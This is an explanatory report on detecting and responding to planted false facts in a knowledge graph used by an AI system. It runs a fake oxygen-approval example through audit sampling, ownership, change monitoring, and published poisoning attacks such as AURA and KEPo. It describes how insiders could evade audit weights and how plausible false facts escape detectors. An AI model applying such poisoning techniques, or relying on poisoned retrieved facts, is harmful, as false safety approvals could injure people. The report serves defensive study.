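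Marchesin and Silvello take their time estimates from Gao and colleagues, who allow 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to verify a fact. At those rates, checking 132 random links from 132 different entities takes about 2.6 hours. In the same test on the 3-million-fact graph, cluster sampling needed 120 links, which would take about 1.1 hours if they came from 24 entities. An oxygen approval would take much longer than 25 seconds to verify, so cluster sampling would save a smaller share of the time.

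Errors about one entity often occur together, so five links about V12 may provide less information than five links about different valves. The *design effect* measures this loss:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of links per entity and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and 120 links are worth only 67 random ones. An interval that ignores this will be too narrow.

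Auditors can use the same designs to separately check entity linking, the step of graph construction where software matches a name in a text to an entity and can mistake V21 for V12. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies them to expert checks of whether the software chose the right entity.

Stratified sampling divides the graph into groups, samples each and weights the results by group size. It saves work when the links within a group are similarly accurate. Grouping entities by how many links they have gave mixed results in earlier research. Marchesin and colleagues instead grouped by language models' answers, which reduced the human checking effort by 11% to 54% compared with sampling without groups or grouping by graph structure. For large graphs, they had the models judge only 0.25% of the links, which would be 2,500 links in the parts graph,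 and trained a smaller model to imitate them on the rest.

People still made the final judgements, for good reason. When Marchesin and colleagues took accuracy estimates directly from the language models, the estimates were off by up to 45%. In *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) also found that models tended to overestimate the accuracy of DBpedia and performed about as well as low-quality human checkers. Overestimating accuracy means accepting too many false facts, which is especially harmful when searching for planted ones.

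### What the interval means

If an audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the graph's true accuracy. Many people instead read a single interval, such as 84% to 94%, as a 95% probability that the accuracy lies in that range. A company that runs one audit usually wants that probability, which the interval doesn't give.

Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, propose using credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the true accuracy with a stated probability. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible accuracies, called a prior, and updates it with the verdicts on the sampled facts. Their algorithm tries several priors at once and stops when any of them gives a narrow enough interval. It reduced checking effort by up to 47% when the audit required high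 precision.

A company could also use last quarter's result as its prior. This reduces the number of checks needed if the graph has changed little, but the audit is partly meant to find out whether it has changed. If a faulty extractor has since added thousands of bad links, a strong prior will pull the estimate towards the old, higher accuracy.

### Planted links barely change the accuracy figure

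A real knowledge graph can contain many ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that NELL, the web-extracted graph behind the NELL-995 test set, has a precision of 74% and contains around 600,000 inaccurate triples.

That estimate is rough. The 74% dates from 2010, when NELL held about 242,000 facts, but 600,000 errors at a 26% error rate imply about 2.3 million facts. The later facts may well have been less accurate, because estimated precision had already fallen during the first 67 days, from 90% for facts added early to 57% for those added towards the end. The people who checked the sample also counted facts that used to be true as correct, which a parts company couldn't do with an expired oxygen approval. Accuracy varies by subject too. The NELL sample that Marchesin and Silvello used contains only sports facts, and 91% of them are correct.

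If the parts graph had NELL's 26% error rate, it would contain 260,000 false links, and the 50 fabricated ones would make up one in 5,200 of them. Correcting all 50 would raise the graph's accuracy from 74% to 74.005%. Auditors would have to check about 997,000 of the million links to get a margin of error as small as that change. A stable accuracy figure is therefore no evidence that the graph is free of planted links.

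A cleaner graph would make fabrications easier to pick out from other errors. At 99% accuracy, it would have 10,000 false links, of which 50, or one in 200, would be fabricated. But an audit of 140 random links would still have only a 0.7% chance of including any of those 50.

### The chance of drawing a fabricated link

Suppose that an audit checks a random fraction f of the links and that m links are fabricated. The chance that the audit leaves out a particular fabricated link is 1 − f. The chance that it leaves out all m is about (1 − f)^m, so the chance of drawing at least one is

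P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^m.

The formula is approximate because each draw slightly changes what remains, but the difference is negligible here. With 1,000 checks in the parts graph, f is 0.001 and

P ≈ 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

For a 95% chance, f has to be about 0.058, which means checking 58,000 links. At five minutes each, that would take one person nearly three years.

Checking only recent additions helps a great deal if the fabrications are among them. Suppose people have added 20,000 links since the last audit, including all 50 fabricated ones. Now 1,000 checks cover 5% of the candidates, and P is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The table shows how this changes with fewer fabrications:

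| Fabricated links | Chance of drawing one, 1,000 checks of the whole graph | Chance of drawing one, 1,000 checks of 20,000 new links | New links to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 19,000 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 23% | 9,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40% | 5,200 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 92% | 1,160 |

If an attacker needs only one false oxygen approval, a random audit will probably miss it. To have a 95% chance of drawing that link, the company would have to check 95% of the new links.

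An audit that finds one fabricated link in a random sample still leaves most of the others in place. If 50 of a knowledge base's 20,000 links are fabricated, a sample of 1,000 will include 2.5 of them on average. Finding one is most useful if provenance records connect it to the rest, for example because one account added them all. An attacker who used several accounts could lose two or three links and keep the others.

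Even if checkers who can recognise every fabrication find none in 1,000 links drawn at random from the whole graph, the graph could still contain about 3,000 fabricated links. With that many, an audit of this size would miss them all 5% of the time.

Cluster sampling saves work when estimating accuracy, but it's a poor choice for finding planted links that share an entity. Suppose the attacker attaches all 50 false links to one valve with 150 links in total. An audit that picks 200 entities and checks five links for each also makes 1,000 checks, but its chance of including a false link is only about 2.6%, because it can find one only if it picks that valve.

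### Checking risky links more often

If the company has time for 1,000 checks a quarter, about two weeks' work for one person, it can concentrate them where a false link is more likely or would do more harm. New links warrant extra checks because no earlier audit has covered them, and links with a single source because one fake document is enough to create them. Approvals for oxygen or other dangerous services also warrant extra checks because an error could injure someone, as do links that the assistant retrieves often, because they can affect many answers. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso's audit framework similarly prioritises facts by their usefulness in later tasks.

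One possible allocation looks like this, with invented results in the last column:

| Group | Links | Checks | Share checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New safety-critical links with one source | 400 | 400 | 100% | 380 |
| Other new links | 19,600 | 400 | 2.0% | 360 |
| Older safety-critical links | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 147 |
| All other links | 970,000 | 50 | 0.005% | 44 |

If V12's false approval is new and has one source, someone is certain to check it, but coverage elsewhere is weaker. If all 50 fabrications were among the other new links, the audit would have a 64% chance of drawing at least one, compared with 92% when the company spread all 1,000 checks evenly over the new links.

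Simply adding up the verdicts from this selection also gives a misleading accuracy figure. The checkers found 931 correct links out of 1,000, or 93.1%. Weighting each group by its size gives 88.1%, because 97% of the graph is in the last group. That estimate still has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, since it depends mostly on 50 checks. The company would do better to estimate accuracy from a separate random sample of about 140 links and use the risk-weighted checks only to look for false links.

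Scores from a detector such as CAGED can also help select links to audit, but they shouldn't be the only criterion. V12's false approval received a good plausibility score, so an audit of only the lowest-scoring links would miss it.

### When the attacker knows the weights

An insider may know how the company allocates its checks. The insider could then plant a second fake bulletin, which would give V12's approval two sources and move it from the first group to the second, reducing its chance of selection from 100% to 2%. If the graph records which services are safety-critical, the insider might be able to remove that label from oxygen service. Someone who can alter timestamps could make the link look old.

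The company can prevent some of this by choosing features that an attacker can't easily change. It can take the arrival time from a log that editors can't write to and keep the list of safety-critical services outside the graph. It can also drop the single-source condition and check every new oxygen approval, however many documents support it.

Retrieval counts are harder to evade, because a false approval can't mislead an engineer unless the assistant retrieves it. A new link has no retrieval history, though, so the company would have to estimate its count from similar links. For V12, it could use the average count for other valves' oxygen approvals.

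Knowing the sampling weights doesn't always help the attacker. If the company checks every new oxygen approval but few paint colours, an attacker can avoid detection by planting a false paint colour, but this achieves very little. The weights fail when the company misjudges what is harmful. For example, it might class cleaning procedures as low-risk, when a false procedure could leave oil inside an oxygen valve. Every group should therefore get some random checks, though 50 checks among 970,000 links are unlikely to deter anyone.

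### How often to audit

An audit limits how long a false link can stay in the graph only if the audit is certain to include that link. In the allocation above, an attacker who plants V12's approval the day after a quarterly audit has about three months before anyone examines it. If the attacker picks a day at random, the average is six weeks. Monthly audits would cut the maximum to one month and the average to two weeks, not counting the time the checks take.

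Monthly audits don't have to involve more checks than quarterly ones. If 20,000 new links arrive each quarter, the company could check 1,000 of them at the end of the quarter or 333 each month. Both schedules cover 5% of the links, so the chance of drawing a planted one is the same, but the monthly audits find it sooner.

The delay can be long for links that the company only samples. An older safety-critical link has a 1.5% chance of being selected each quarter. If the company draws a fresh random sample every time, the average wait is about 67 quarters, or nearly 17 years. It could instead put the 10,000 links in a secret random order and work through them without repeats. The wait would then be at most 17 years, and about eight on average. That's still far too long for oxygen approvals, so the company would need to spend more on this group or define it more narrowly.

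Spreading fabrications over time doesn't help the attacker much against random sampling. If the company checks a random 5% of new links in every audit, it has a 92% chance of drawing at least one of 50 fabricated links, whether they arrive together or over a year. When they arrive gradually, the company may find one before the attacker has finished. If the attacker plants 12 in the first quarter, the first audit has a 46% chance of drawing at least one.

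If the snapshot date is predictable, an insider could delete the false approval just before the company takes the snapshot and restore it afterwards. Random, unannounced dates make this harder. Frequent snapshots could also reveal that the approval was deleted and restored, even if the audit itself missed the link.

### Measuring what the auditors miss

The detection formula gives the chance that a fabricated link reaches a checker, but the checker might still accept it. If a checker recognises a fabricated link with probability d, the chance that the audit finds at least one becomes

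P ≈ 1 − (1 − fd)^m.

The company can estimate d by adding known false links to the auditors' list. Someone outside the audit team should write these links and keep secret which ones they are until the audit ends. The false links should appear only in the auditors' list and a test folder of supporting documents, because the assistant could retrieve them from the live graph.

Suppose the company mixes 40 test errors of four kinds into an audit and gets these results:

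| Test error | Added | Missed by the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped value | 10 | 1 |
| Fact about V21 attached to V12 | 10 | 2 |
| False approval citing a data sheet that doesn't support it | 10 | 1 |
| False approval supported by a fake bulletin | 10 | 8 |

Auditors miss 30% of errors overall, so d is 0.7. If this rate applied to the 50 fabrications among 20,000 new links, the chance that 1,000 checks would find at least one would fall from 92% to 83%. But if every fabrication has a fake bulletin behind it, d is only 0.2 and the chance is about 40%. The company should therefore look at the miss rate for each kind of error, and in this case tell auditors to confirm bulletins with the supplier.

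Ten test errors of one kind give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If auditors miss eight of them, the result is compatible with a true miss rate from 49% to 94% by the Wilson formula. More test errors would narrow the range but take more of the auditors' time. The company can combine results from several audits if the checkers and procedures stay the same.

Auditors can also use test errors to correct their estimate of how common ordinary mistakes are. If they find errors in 7% of real links but miss 30% of comparable test errors, the true error rate is probably about 10%. This assumes that they don't reject correct links. Adding some correct links that look suspicious, such as a genuine approval for an unusual alloy, would test that assumption.

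The results depend on how well the test errors resemble a real attack. An engineer who invents a fake bulletin quickly may leave clues that a determined attacker would avoid, such as a certificate number in the wrong format. Auditors may also work more carefully when they know that some links are tests. This improves the audit, but only while the company keeps using test errors.

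## Named owners, change records and response

Detectors and audits produce lists of doubtful links, and someone then has to decide which links are false and remove them. That takes knowledge of the subject and permission to edit the graph, and one person often won't have both. A valve engineer may see that V12's seal is wrong for oxygen but have no editing rights, while a database administrator can delete any link but may not be able to tell a false oxygen approval from a genuine one. If alerts go to a mailbox that both of them read, each may assume that the other is dealing with V12.

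An owner is a named person who answers for a defined part of the graph and has the knowledge and authority to do so. Wikidata provides some indirect evidence that knowledge matters. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports that vandalism in Wikidata's non-English text lasts more than twice as long as vandalism in English. One likely reason is that fewer of the volunteers who check edits can read the other languages.

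Wikidata research measures detectors and volunteer checks but doesn't compare data that has a named owner with data that has none, so the case for owners rests on reasoning and practice. A company could test this by giving half of its subject areas to named owners and leaving the rest to a shared mailbox. It could then plant test errors in copies of both halves and compare how many errors people found in each half and how quickly.

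### What an owner holds

For the oxygen approvals in the parts graph, the owner's duties might look like this:

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| A defined part of the graph | Every "approved for" or "prohibited in" link to oxygen service, plus the related cleaning procedures and lubricants |
| A review date | The first working day of each month |
| An alert queue | Every alert on those links, whether it comes from a detector, an auditor or a user |
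| A deadline | Quarantine within an hour, a decision within two working days |
| A record of decisions | Verdict, evidence, date and name for every alert, including dismissed ones |

Either the person who looks after that range of valves or the oxygen specialist could own V12's oxygen approval, and the company has to pick one. The specialist is the better choice because judging the approval takes knowledge of oxygen. A nightly program can list links that have no owner or more than one.

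Owners should record dismissed alerts as well as confirmed ones. If a detector flags the same link again next month, the owner can see what has changed since the last decision. An auditor can also check whether the owner dismissed an alert about false information.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that on 4 April a weekly check reports that the certificate number on V12's oxygen approval isn't in the certifier's register. The alert goes to the owner of the oxygen approvals.

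She quarantines the link before she investigates. It stays in the graph as evidence, but the retriever skips it. She also quarantines its source, Bulletin 114, because the assistant could otherwise still quote it. If the approval turns out to be genuine, an engineer will have waited a day or two for an answer about V12, which is far less harmful than a fire. But if someone disputes a warning, such as (Valve V40, prohibited in, oxygen service), the assistant should keep showing it, marked as disputed, until the owner has decided. Hiding it could make V40 look safe.

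Next she checks the source. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists several ways to test whether a document is authentic, including checking its metadata, authorship, digital signature and hash. The bulletin has no signature, and its metadata shows that someone created the file an hour before uploading it. Neither fact proves forgery, so she calls the supplier and learns that its latest bulletin is number 113, which means the approval is false.

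The provenance record shows that a purchasing clerk's account uploaded the bulletin at 02:10 on 14 March. The clerk was asleep at the time, and the login came from an unfamiliar address, so someone probably stole the password. The security team disables the account. It uploaded six documents that night, and the extractor drew 74 links from them. The owner sends the links outside her area to the owners responsible for them, and together they find that 50 of the 74 are false.

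Searching for a writer's other entries often turns up more bad ones. In *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017) used a collection of about 198,000 vandal edits by about 96,000 users, an average of roughly two each. The company should also look for uploads made under other names from the same address or with the same wording.

It makes sense to remove the 50 false links and use the 13 March snapshot only to restore anything that the stolen account deleted or overwrote. Restoring the whole snapshot would be the quickest rollback, but at 20,000 new links a quarter, it would also discard about 4,600 links that the company has added since. The other 24 links are true statements that the attacker copied from genuine data sheets to make the bulletins convincing. They can stay if another document supports them.

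The company then has to move the six documents out of the source folder before the indexer runs again, or the indexer will extract the same false links overnight. After re-indexing, the company regenerates the affected descriptions and summaries, as it would after a traceback. It also clears stored copies of past answers and checks the memory of any agent that may have saved V12's approval.

The log of retrieved links shows that 14 answers to nine engineers relied on the false approval. In a notice to each engineer, the company names V12, quotes the false statement, gives the dates and asks whether anyone has ordered or fitted the valve. Without the log, the company would have to warn everyone who used the assistant during those three weeks.

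### Monitoring changes

The weekly check found the bulletin three weeks late. A rule that monitors changes could have raised an alert the same night. One such rule is *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*, from the search and security software company Elastic. It covers knowledge bases on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building language-model applications. Every five minutes, it searches Amazon's activity log for accounts that have added or deleted documents, started an indexing job, or altered a knowledge base or its data source. It raises an alert the first time an account does any of these things within a set period.

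The rule could have raised an alert within minutes of 02:10 if the clerk had never uploaded a document before, but probably not if the clerk uploaded supplier bulletins every week, because the account would already be familiar. For the same reason, the rule would miss an insider whose job is to maintain the documents.

By default, the rule also misses the direct addition or deletion of documents, which Elastic considers the main route for poisoning. Amazon doesn't log these operations unless the customer turns that logging on. Until then, the rule covers only indexing jobs and configuration changes.

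Planned updates and automated deployments will cause false alarms. Elastic advises reviewers to look for a matching change request, check where the connection came from and examine what the account added. If nobody authorised the change, Elastic recommends suspending the knowledge base, returning it to a known good state, replacing any stolen credentials and auditing recent additions. Suspending the whole knowledge base is sensible when nobody knows how far the tampering goes, but it would also stop the assistant from answering questions about the unaffected parts. Elastic gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the rule.

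The parts company could add a rule that raises an alert for every new or altered oxygen approval, even when the change comes from a familiar account. With a few hundred such links a quarter, reviewers could read them all.

### How Wikidata patrols its edits

Wikidata monitors changes on a much larger scale. Volunteers called patrollers review edits after they go live, so some bad edits reach the public before a patroller catches them. In 2017 someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem to the pop song "Despacito". According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, iPhone users who asked for the anthem got that answer.

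In early 2016, people were making about 80,000 edits a day to Wikidata, too many for patrollers to read. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, trained a classifier to score each edit so that patrollers could start with the riskiest. In their test, the top-scoring 1.8% of edits contained 89% of the vandalism. At the 2016 rate, that share would be about 1,440 edits a day.

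Trokhymovych and colleagues' results show that finding the rest takes much more work. Their model converts each change, including changes to triples, into text for a language model to assess, then combines that assessment with information about the edit and the editor, such as the account's age.

| Share of vandalism found | Share of edits to review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 29% |

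ORES, the older system that Wikidata was using, required patrollers to review 55% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism.

Most of the reviewed edits would be harmless. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept all the reverted edits that passed their filters but only a sample of the others, so reverted edits made up 6.2% of the test set. Heindorf and colleagues put vandalism at about 0.2% of real edits. If the new model performed equally well at that rate, patrollers aiming to find 99% of the vandalism would read about 120 edits for each one that was vandalism, compared with about five in the test.

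The percentages also leave out vandalism that nobody noticed, because the researchers used past reverts to decide which edits were bad. Estimates of the unnoticed share differ widely. Heindorf and colleagues suggest that editors missed about 800,000 vandal edits, four times as many as they rolled back. Sarabadani and colleagues found only 17 cases of vandalism in a sample of 10,000 edits, after checking the reverted edits, the highest-scoring ones and a selection of the rest. At that rate, Heindorf and colleagues' 82 million edits would include about 140,000 vandal edits in total.

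Trokhymovych and colleagues also had an experienced editor judge 1,000 edits directly. The editor was unsure about 245, and the researchers left those out, which probably made the test easier. Wikidata covers nearly every subject, so no editor can know all of it. An owner who works with oxygen valves should be unsure about oxygen approvals less often.

Wikimedia has published the new model's scores as a live stream since July 2026, according to *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*, a page on Phabricator, its engineers' task tracker. The updates there cover speed and capacity but not how much vandalism people have caught with the scores. Older evidence suggests that automated detection helps. Sarabadani and colleagues cite research finding that when Wikipedia's detection tools were offline, editors took longer to revert vandalism and vandalised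 articles got twice as many views.

### When the owner is the risk

Wikidata's patrollers concentrate on edits by people they don't yet trust. In June 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, the software automatically marked 97.3% of edits as patrolled because they came from bots, administrators or trusted members. Some exemption is hard to avoid because there are so many edits. Engineers measured about five changes a second in a short sample that year, and at that rate the remaining 2.7% is still nearly 12,000 edits a day.

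Sarabadani and colleagues built the same trust into their classifier. About 92% of the edits in their data came from trusted users, and they labelled all of these as sound, including 1,188 that someone had reverted. A check of 100 such reverted edits gave them some justification, since it found seven honest mistakes and no vandalism. But a classifier trained on those labels can't learn what a malicious insider's edits look like.

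The classifier also depended heavily on information about the editor. It scored 0.403 with that information and 0.014 without it, on a scale that combines precision and detection rate, where 1 is perfect. Trokhymovych and colleagues made better use of content, and their model performed about as well without editor information as it did without content.

The parts company would take a bigger risk if it exempted its named owners from review. The owner of the oxygen approvals could add a false approval and then dismiss the alert about it. Digital signatures wouldn't prevent this, since RAGShield's signatures did nothing against insiders who added documents.

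MediaWiki, the software Wikidata runs on, doesn't let users approve their own edits by marking them as patrolled, according to Hergipedia's *Hilfe:Patrolled edits*, a copy of an old help page. But accounts with the "autopatrol" right are exempt from that check, and only administrators had this right by default.

The company should allow no exemptions for oxygen approvals. A second reviewer who knows the subject should check each new approval against its source before reading the owner's reasons. Checking 400 new links a quarter at five minutes each takes about 33 hours.

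The second reviewer's expertise matters. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, an engineer preparing the new Wikidata model for service found that it gave the expected scores on all six test edits. One of the model's developers then read the code and noticed that it used a fixed list of names for entities. The model would have mishandled edits involving entities missing from the list, which the six tests hadn't revealed.

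A second review adds no protection if the reviewer approves everything without looking, or if the owner also controls the reviewer's account. A separate auditor can check for both by sampling approved links, adding test errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, and examining the login records. The auditor shouldn't report to the owner, and the owner shouldn't be able to edit the change log.

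Ownership can also lapse without anyone noticing. The Wikimedia form for requesting a new model has a question about which team will own it. The answer for the Wikidata model named the team that developed it and the team that wanted it in service, but didn't specify which would own it. At the parts company, the oxygen specialist might change jobs while alerts keep arriving in an inbox that nobody reads. The company can name a deputy for each owner, compare the list of owners with staff records and send overdue alerts to a manager.

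Even a conscientious owner can get too many alerts to check. If the company divided the earlier detector's 20,044 flags among 20 owners, each would get about 1,000, or 84 hours of reading, to find two or three fabricated links. After hundreds of false alarms, many people would start dismissing alerts without checking them. Sending owners only the alerts on new or safety-critical links would help, as would grouping alerts that come from the same document. Unread alerts shouldn't close automatically, because an attacker could then hide one false approval among many harmless alerts.

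Rotating owners limits how long a careless or dishonest one can go undetected. If ownership changes every year or two, the new owner can recheck a sample of the alerts that the previous one dismissed. But new owners will know their part of the knowledge base less well at first, so the previous owner should stay available for questions while giving up editing rights.

### What official texts ask for

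The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply only to high-risk systems, a category that the Act defines elsewhere. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Neither text calls for a named owner of data:

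| Subject | Article 15 | AI Data Security |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, for high-risk systems | Guidance for organisations that use AI |
| Poisoned training data | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate | Detailed advice |
| Knowledge bases used for answers | Not mentioned | Included in data used to "operate" AI systems, but most of the poisoning advice concerns training |
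| Insiders | Not mentioned | Organisations should secure data against them from the moment it arrives |
| Change records | Not mentioned | A signed, append-only record of changes, with each revision signed by the person who made it |
| Named data owner | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Article 15 could still apply to a planted bulletin in a high-risk system. It covers inputs designed to make a model err, and retrieved text is arguably an input. It also requires "technical and organisational measures" against errors and inconsistencies, and these measures could include named owners and audits. Article 15 applies less clearly to insiders, because its main security requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties", and an owner who abuses her editing rights is neither unauthorised nor a third party in the usual sense.

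The NSA guidance is more useful for keeping change records. An append-only record lets people add entries but not alter or delete earlier ones, so an owner couldn't hide a change after making it. The signature on each revision also makes it easier to check that different people wrote and approved a link.

The guidance is less helpful for recognising an attack. It suggests that slow changes in a system's performance usually come from natural drift in the data, while sudden, large changes are more likely to come from an attack. A company that relied on this distinction would miss an attack that caused a single false oxygen approval.

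The NSA refers readers to publications from NIST, the US standards agency, for risk assessments and general security controls, but does not set out what those publications require of data owners. A company that follows NIST's publications, OWASP's guidance or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, would need to check each one for rules on ownership.

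## Why plausible false facts escape detection

A check against the certifier's register, which is outside the graph, triggered the alert that exposed V12's false oxygen approval. Detectors that examine only the graph would probably have missed the false link. Better training wouldn't necessarily help, because these detectors measure how unusual a link is, and a false link can be ordinary.

### Unusual links and false links

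Suppose a plausibility scorer gives four links in the parts graph a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means that the link looks suspicious:

| Link | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (Valve V12, approved for, Rotterdam) | False | 0.01 |
| (Valve V58, approved for, liquid hydrogen) | True | 0.22 |
| (Valve V30, approved for, oxygen service) | True | 0.93 |
| (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service) | False | 0.94 |

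If reviewers check every link that scores below 0.1, they find the nonsensical link about Rotterdam. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 adds only V58's approval, which is true but scores low because V58 is the company's first valve for hydrogen. To catch V12's false oxygen approval, reviewers need a cutoff above 0.94, which also flags V30's genuine approval and probably most of the other true links in the graph.

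Attackers can choose false facts that an anomaly detector will score as plausible. True facts about new products, recalls and withdrawn approvals can score badly because they look unusual when they first arrive. If a company automatically deleted low-scoring links from its knowledge base, it could delete a warning about a valve that it had sold for oxygen lines for years.

Plausible false facts are a bigger problem in fields where people build knowledge graphs partly to find unexpected links. Yang and colleagues note that people use graphs built from medical papers to generate hypotheses and validate discoveries. Their attack, Scorpius, plants false links between drugs and diseases through invented medical text. A real new use for an old drug would also appear as an unexpected link between a known drug and a known disease, so a filter that removed all such links would also remove the discoveries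 researchers are looking for.

Reading the text more closely doesn't expose a plausible false fact. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planted passage as ordinary and well formed except that it is false, and says that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures".

### When true and false links look the same

A detector scores a link using information such as its wording, neighbourhood and provenance. If a true link and a false link match on all the information the detector uses, they get the same score, and any cutoff flags both or neither. Training on labelled examples can't separate them, because the same information would appear with both labels.

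Two links rarely match in every detail, so it's more useful to compare groups. Let P(x) be the share of fabricated links with information x, and Q(x) the share of sound links with it. For any detector that uses only x,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two groups. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

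Suppose a detector's only input is whether an approval has a certificate number. Sound approvals have one 95% of the time, and fabricated approvals 80% of the time. The total variation distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Flagging every approval without a number gives a detection rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 5%, and no other rule using the same input can produce a gap larger than these 15 points. If attackers start including a number 95% of the time, the distance falls to 0. The detector then does no better than picking links at random, and in the parts graph only one in every 20,000 flagged links would be a fabrication.

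The experiment behind the CCA detector fits this pattern, since existing detectors did much worse on false triples that resembled true ones. The argument still allows plausible lies to be detected. If someone looks up the certificate numbers, x also includes the register's result, "valid" for V30 and "no such certificate" for V12. A detector fails only when the attacker has matched all the information it relies on, and experiments can measure how closely attackers match it in practice.

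### AURA hides false facts in a graph on purpose

Perhaps the most demanding published test comes from a system designed to protect graphs. *Making Theft Useless* describes AURA, which adds plausible false facts to a company's own graph so that anyone who steals a copy gets wrong answers. In outline, it works like this:

1. A program looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in the graph.
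2. For each node, it generates false candidates. Some are links that a link-prediction model considers likely but the graph doesn't contain. Others are invented entities that copy the links of real ones.
3. It measures how much each candidate changes a GraphRAG system's answers and keeps the most harmful one.
4. It attaches an encrypted tag to every node and link, marking it as genuine or false. The owner's system has the key and removes the false items before the model reads them.

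The researchers tested AURA on four datasets with four language models. Without the key, a system gave wrong answers to 94% to 96% of the questions it had answered correctly from the clean graph. With the key, its answers were the same as those from the clean graph.

They then tried to find the false facts without the key. They did this on MetaQA, a set of questions with a graph of facts about films, to which AURA had added 252,145 false triples:

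| Method | What it examines | False triples found |
|---|---|---|
| OddBall | The shape of each node's neighbourhood | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Whether a triple fits embeddings learned from random walks through the graph | 3.3% |
| OddBall and Node2Vec together | Both of these | 5.5% |
| SEKA | A combination of structural and semantic features | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | The distance ‖h + r − t‖ | 19.8% |

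After the TransE clean-up, 80.2% of the false triples remained, and the system still gave wrong answers to 82.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

TransE's result is the most relevant to the parts company, which could train it on a snapshot of its graph from before the attack, if it has one. *Making Theft Useless* calls this test impossible in practice because a thief wouldn't have the clean graph. If TransE performed equally well on the company's graph, it would find about 10 of the 50 fabricated links.

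There are several reasons not to rely on the exact percentages, however. The paper doesn't report how many true triples each method flagged. If OddBall also flagged 4.1% of the true ones, it did no better than chance. The clean MetaQA graph has only about 135,000 triples, so false triples outnumbered true ones by nearly two to one. OddBall looks for nodes that differ from most of the graph, but most of the facts in this graph were false. In the parts graph, by contrast, only one link in 20,000 is fabricated.

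Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. When the researchers added only invented entities, the structural check found 20.7% of the false triples. When they added only predicted links, the semantic check found 28.7%. AURA mixes the two, yet the structural check found only 4.1% of its false triples and the semantic check only 3.3%. If a triple's chance of detection depended only on how AURA made it, no mixture could produce both of these rates. The structural result would require at most 20% of the triples to come from invented entities, and the semantic result at least 88%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Detection may depend on the rest of the graph, or the selection step may favour inconspicuous candidates.

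A few of the "false" links may be true. Link prediction is usually used to find facts missing from a graph, and AURA's formula excludes only the tail it is replacing. If a film has several actors, the predicted replacement could be another member of the cast. Selecting for harm probably removes most of these cases, since a true fact is less likely to spoil an answer.

### What a company has that a thief doesn't

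AURA's results apply to someone who has stolen a graph, and a company checking its own graph has several advantages over a thief.

The company can check links against their source documents. This check should flag AURA's predicted links, which come from a model instead of a document.

The parts company can also ask experts. *Making Theft Useless* assumes that the thief won't, because anyone with a team of specialists could build their own graph instead of stealing one. But the company already employs valve engineers, and its oxygen specialist can judge V12's approval, which OddBall can't do.

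The owner in AURA's tests had the greatest advantage because it could read secret tags that marked the false facts. It removed every false fact that the system retrieved without having to judge whether any fact was true. An attacker who poisons the parts graph won't tag the false links, but the company could tag the links it has approved and treat any link without a valid tag as unchecked. Each tag would have to depend on the content of its link, or an attacker could copy the tag from V30's approval to V12's. Tags also wouldn't stop an insider who holds the key.

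Unlike most attackers, AURA's developers had the complete graph, a link-prediction model trained for the task and a GraphRAG system on which to test each candidate. An outsider who uploads one bulletin would have to guess which false link fits best, but an insider might have almost all of these resources.

### A false fact presented as an update

The attack in *KEPo* uses source text to present the false answer as the latest stage of a development that began with the true one, much as ToxicRAG does for ordinary RAG.

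Plausible false facts can be harder to catch with detectors that look for surprising text. *KEPo* measures surprise by conditional perplexity, which is the perplexity of a new text to a model given the existing text. A flat contradiction of the existing text is improbable, so its perplexity is high. A text that starts from the accepted fact and moves gradually towards the false one is easier to predict, so its perplexity is lower. The paper derives this mathematically, assuming that the connecting text is more predictable than the bare false claim.

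Genuine supplier bulletins have the same form as the fake one. If the parts company told its assistant to prefer the most recent source, the assistant would follow either kind. An older data sheet that doesn't mention oxygen wouldn't expose the fake, because the bulletin itself explains why the two differ.

The researchers tested three defences on questions about stories and medical guidelines, using the search mode that relies on summaries of the graph:

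| Defence | Poisoned text that remained | Attack success, stories | Attack success, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| Rewording the question | 99.0–99.5% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | 98.9–99.7% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Filtering text that looks like a command | 98.6–98.8% | 41.0% | 42.9% |

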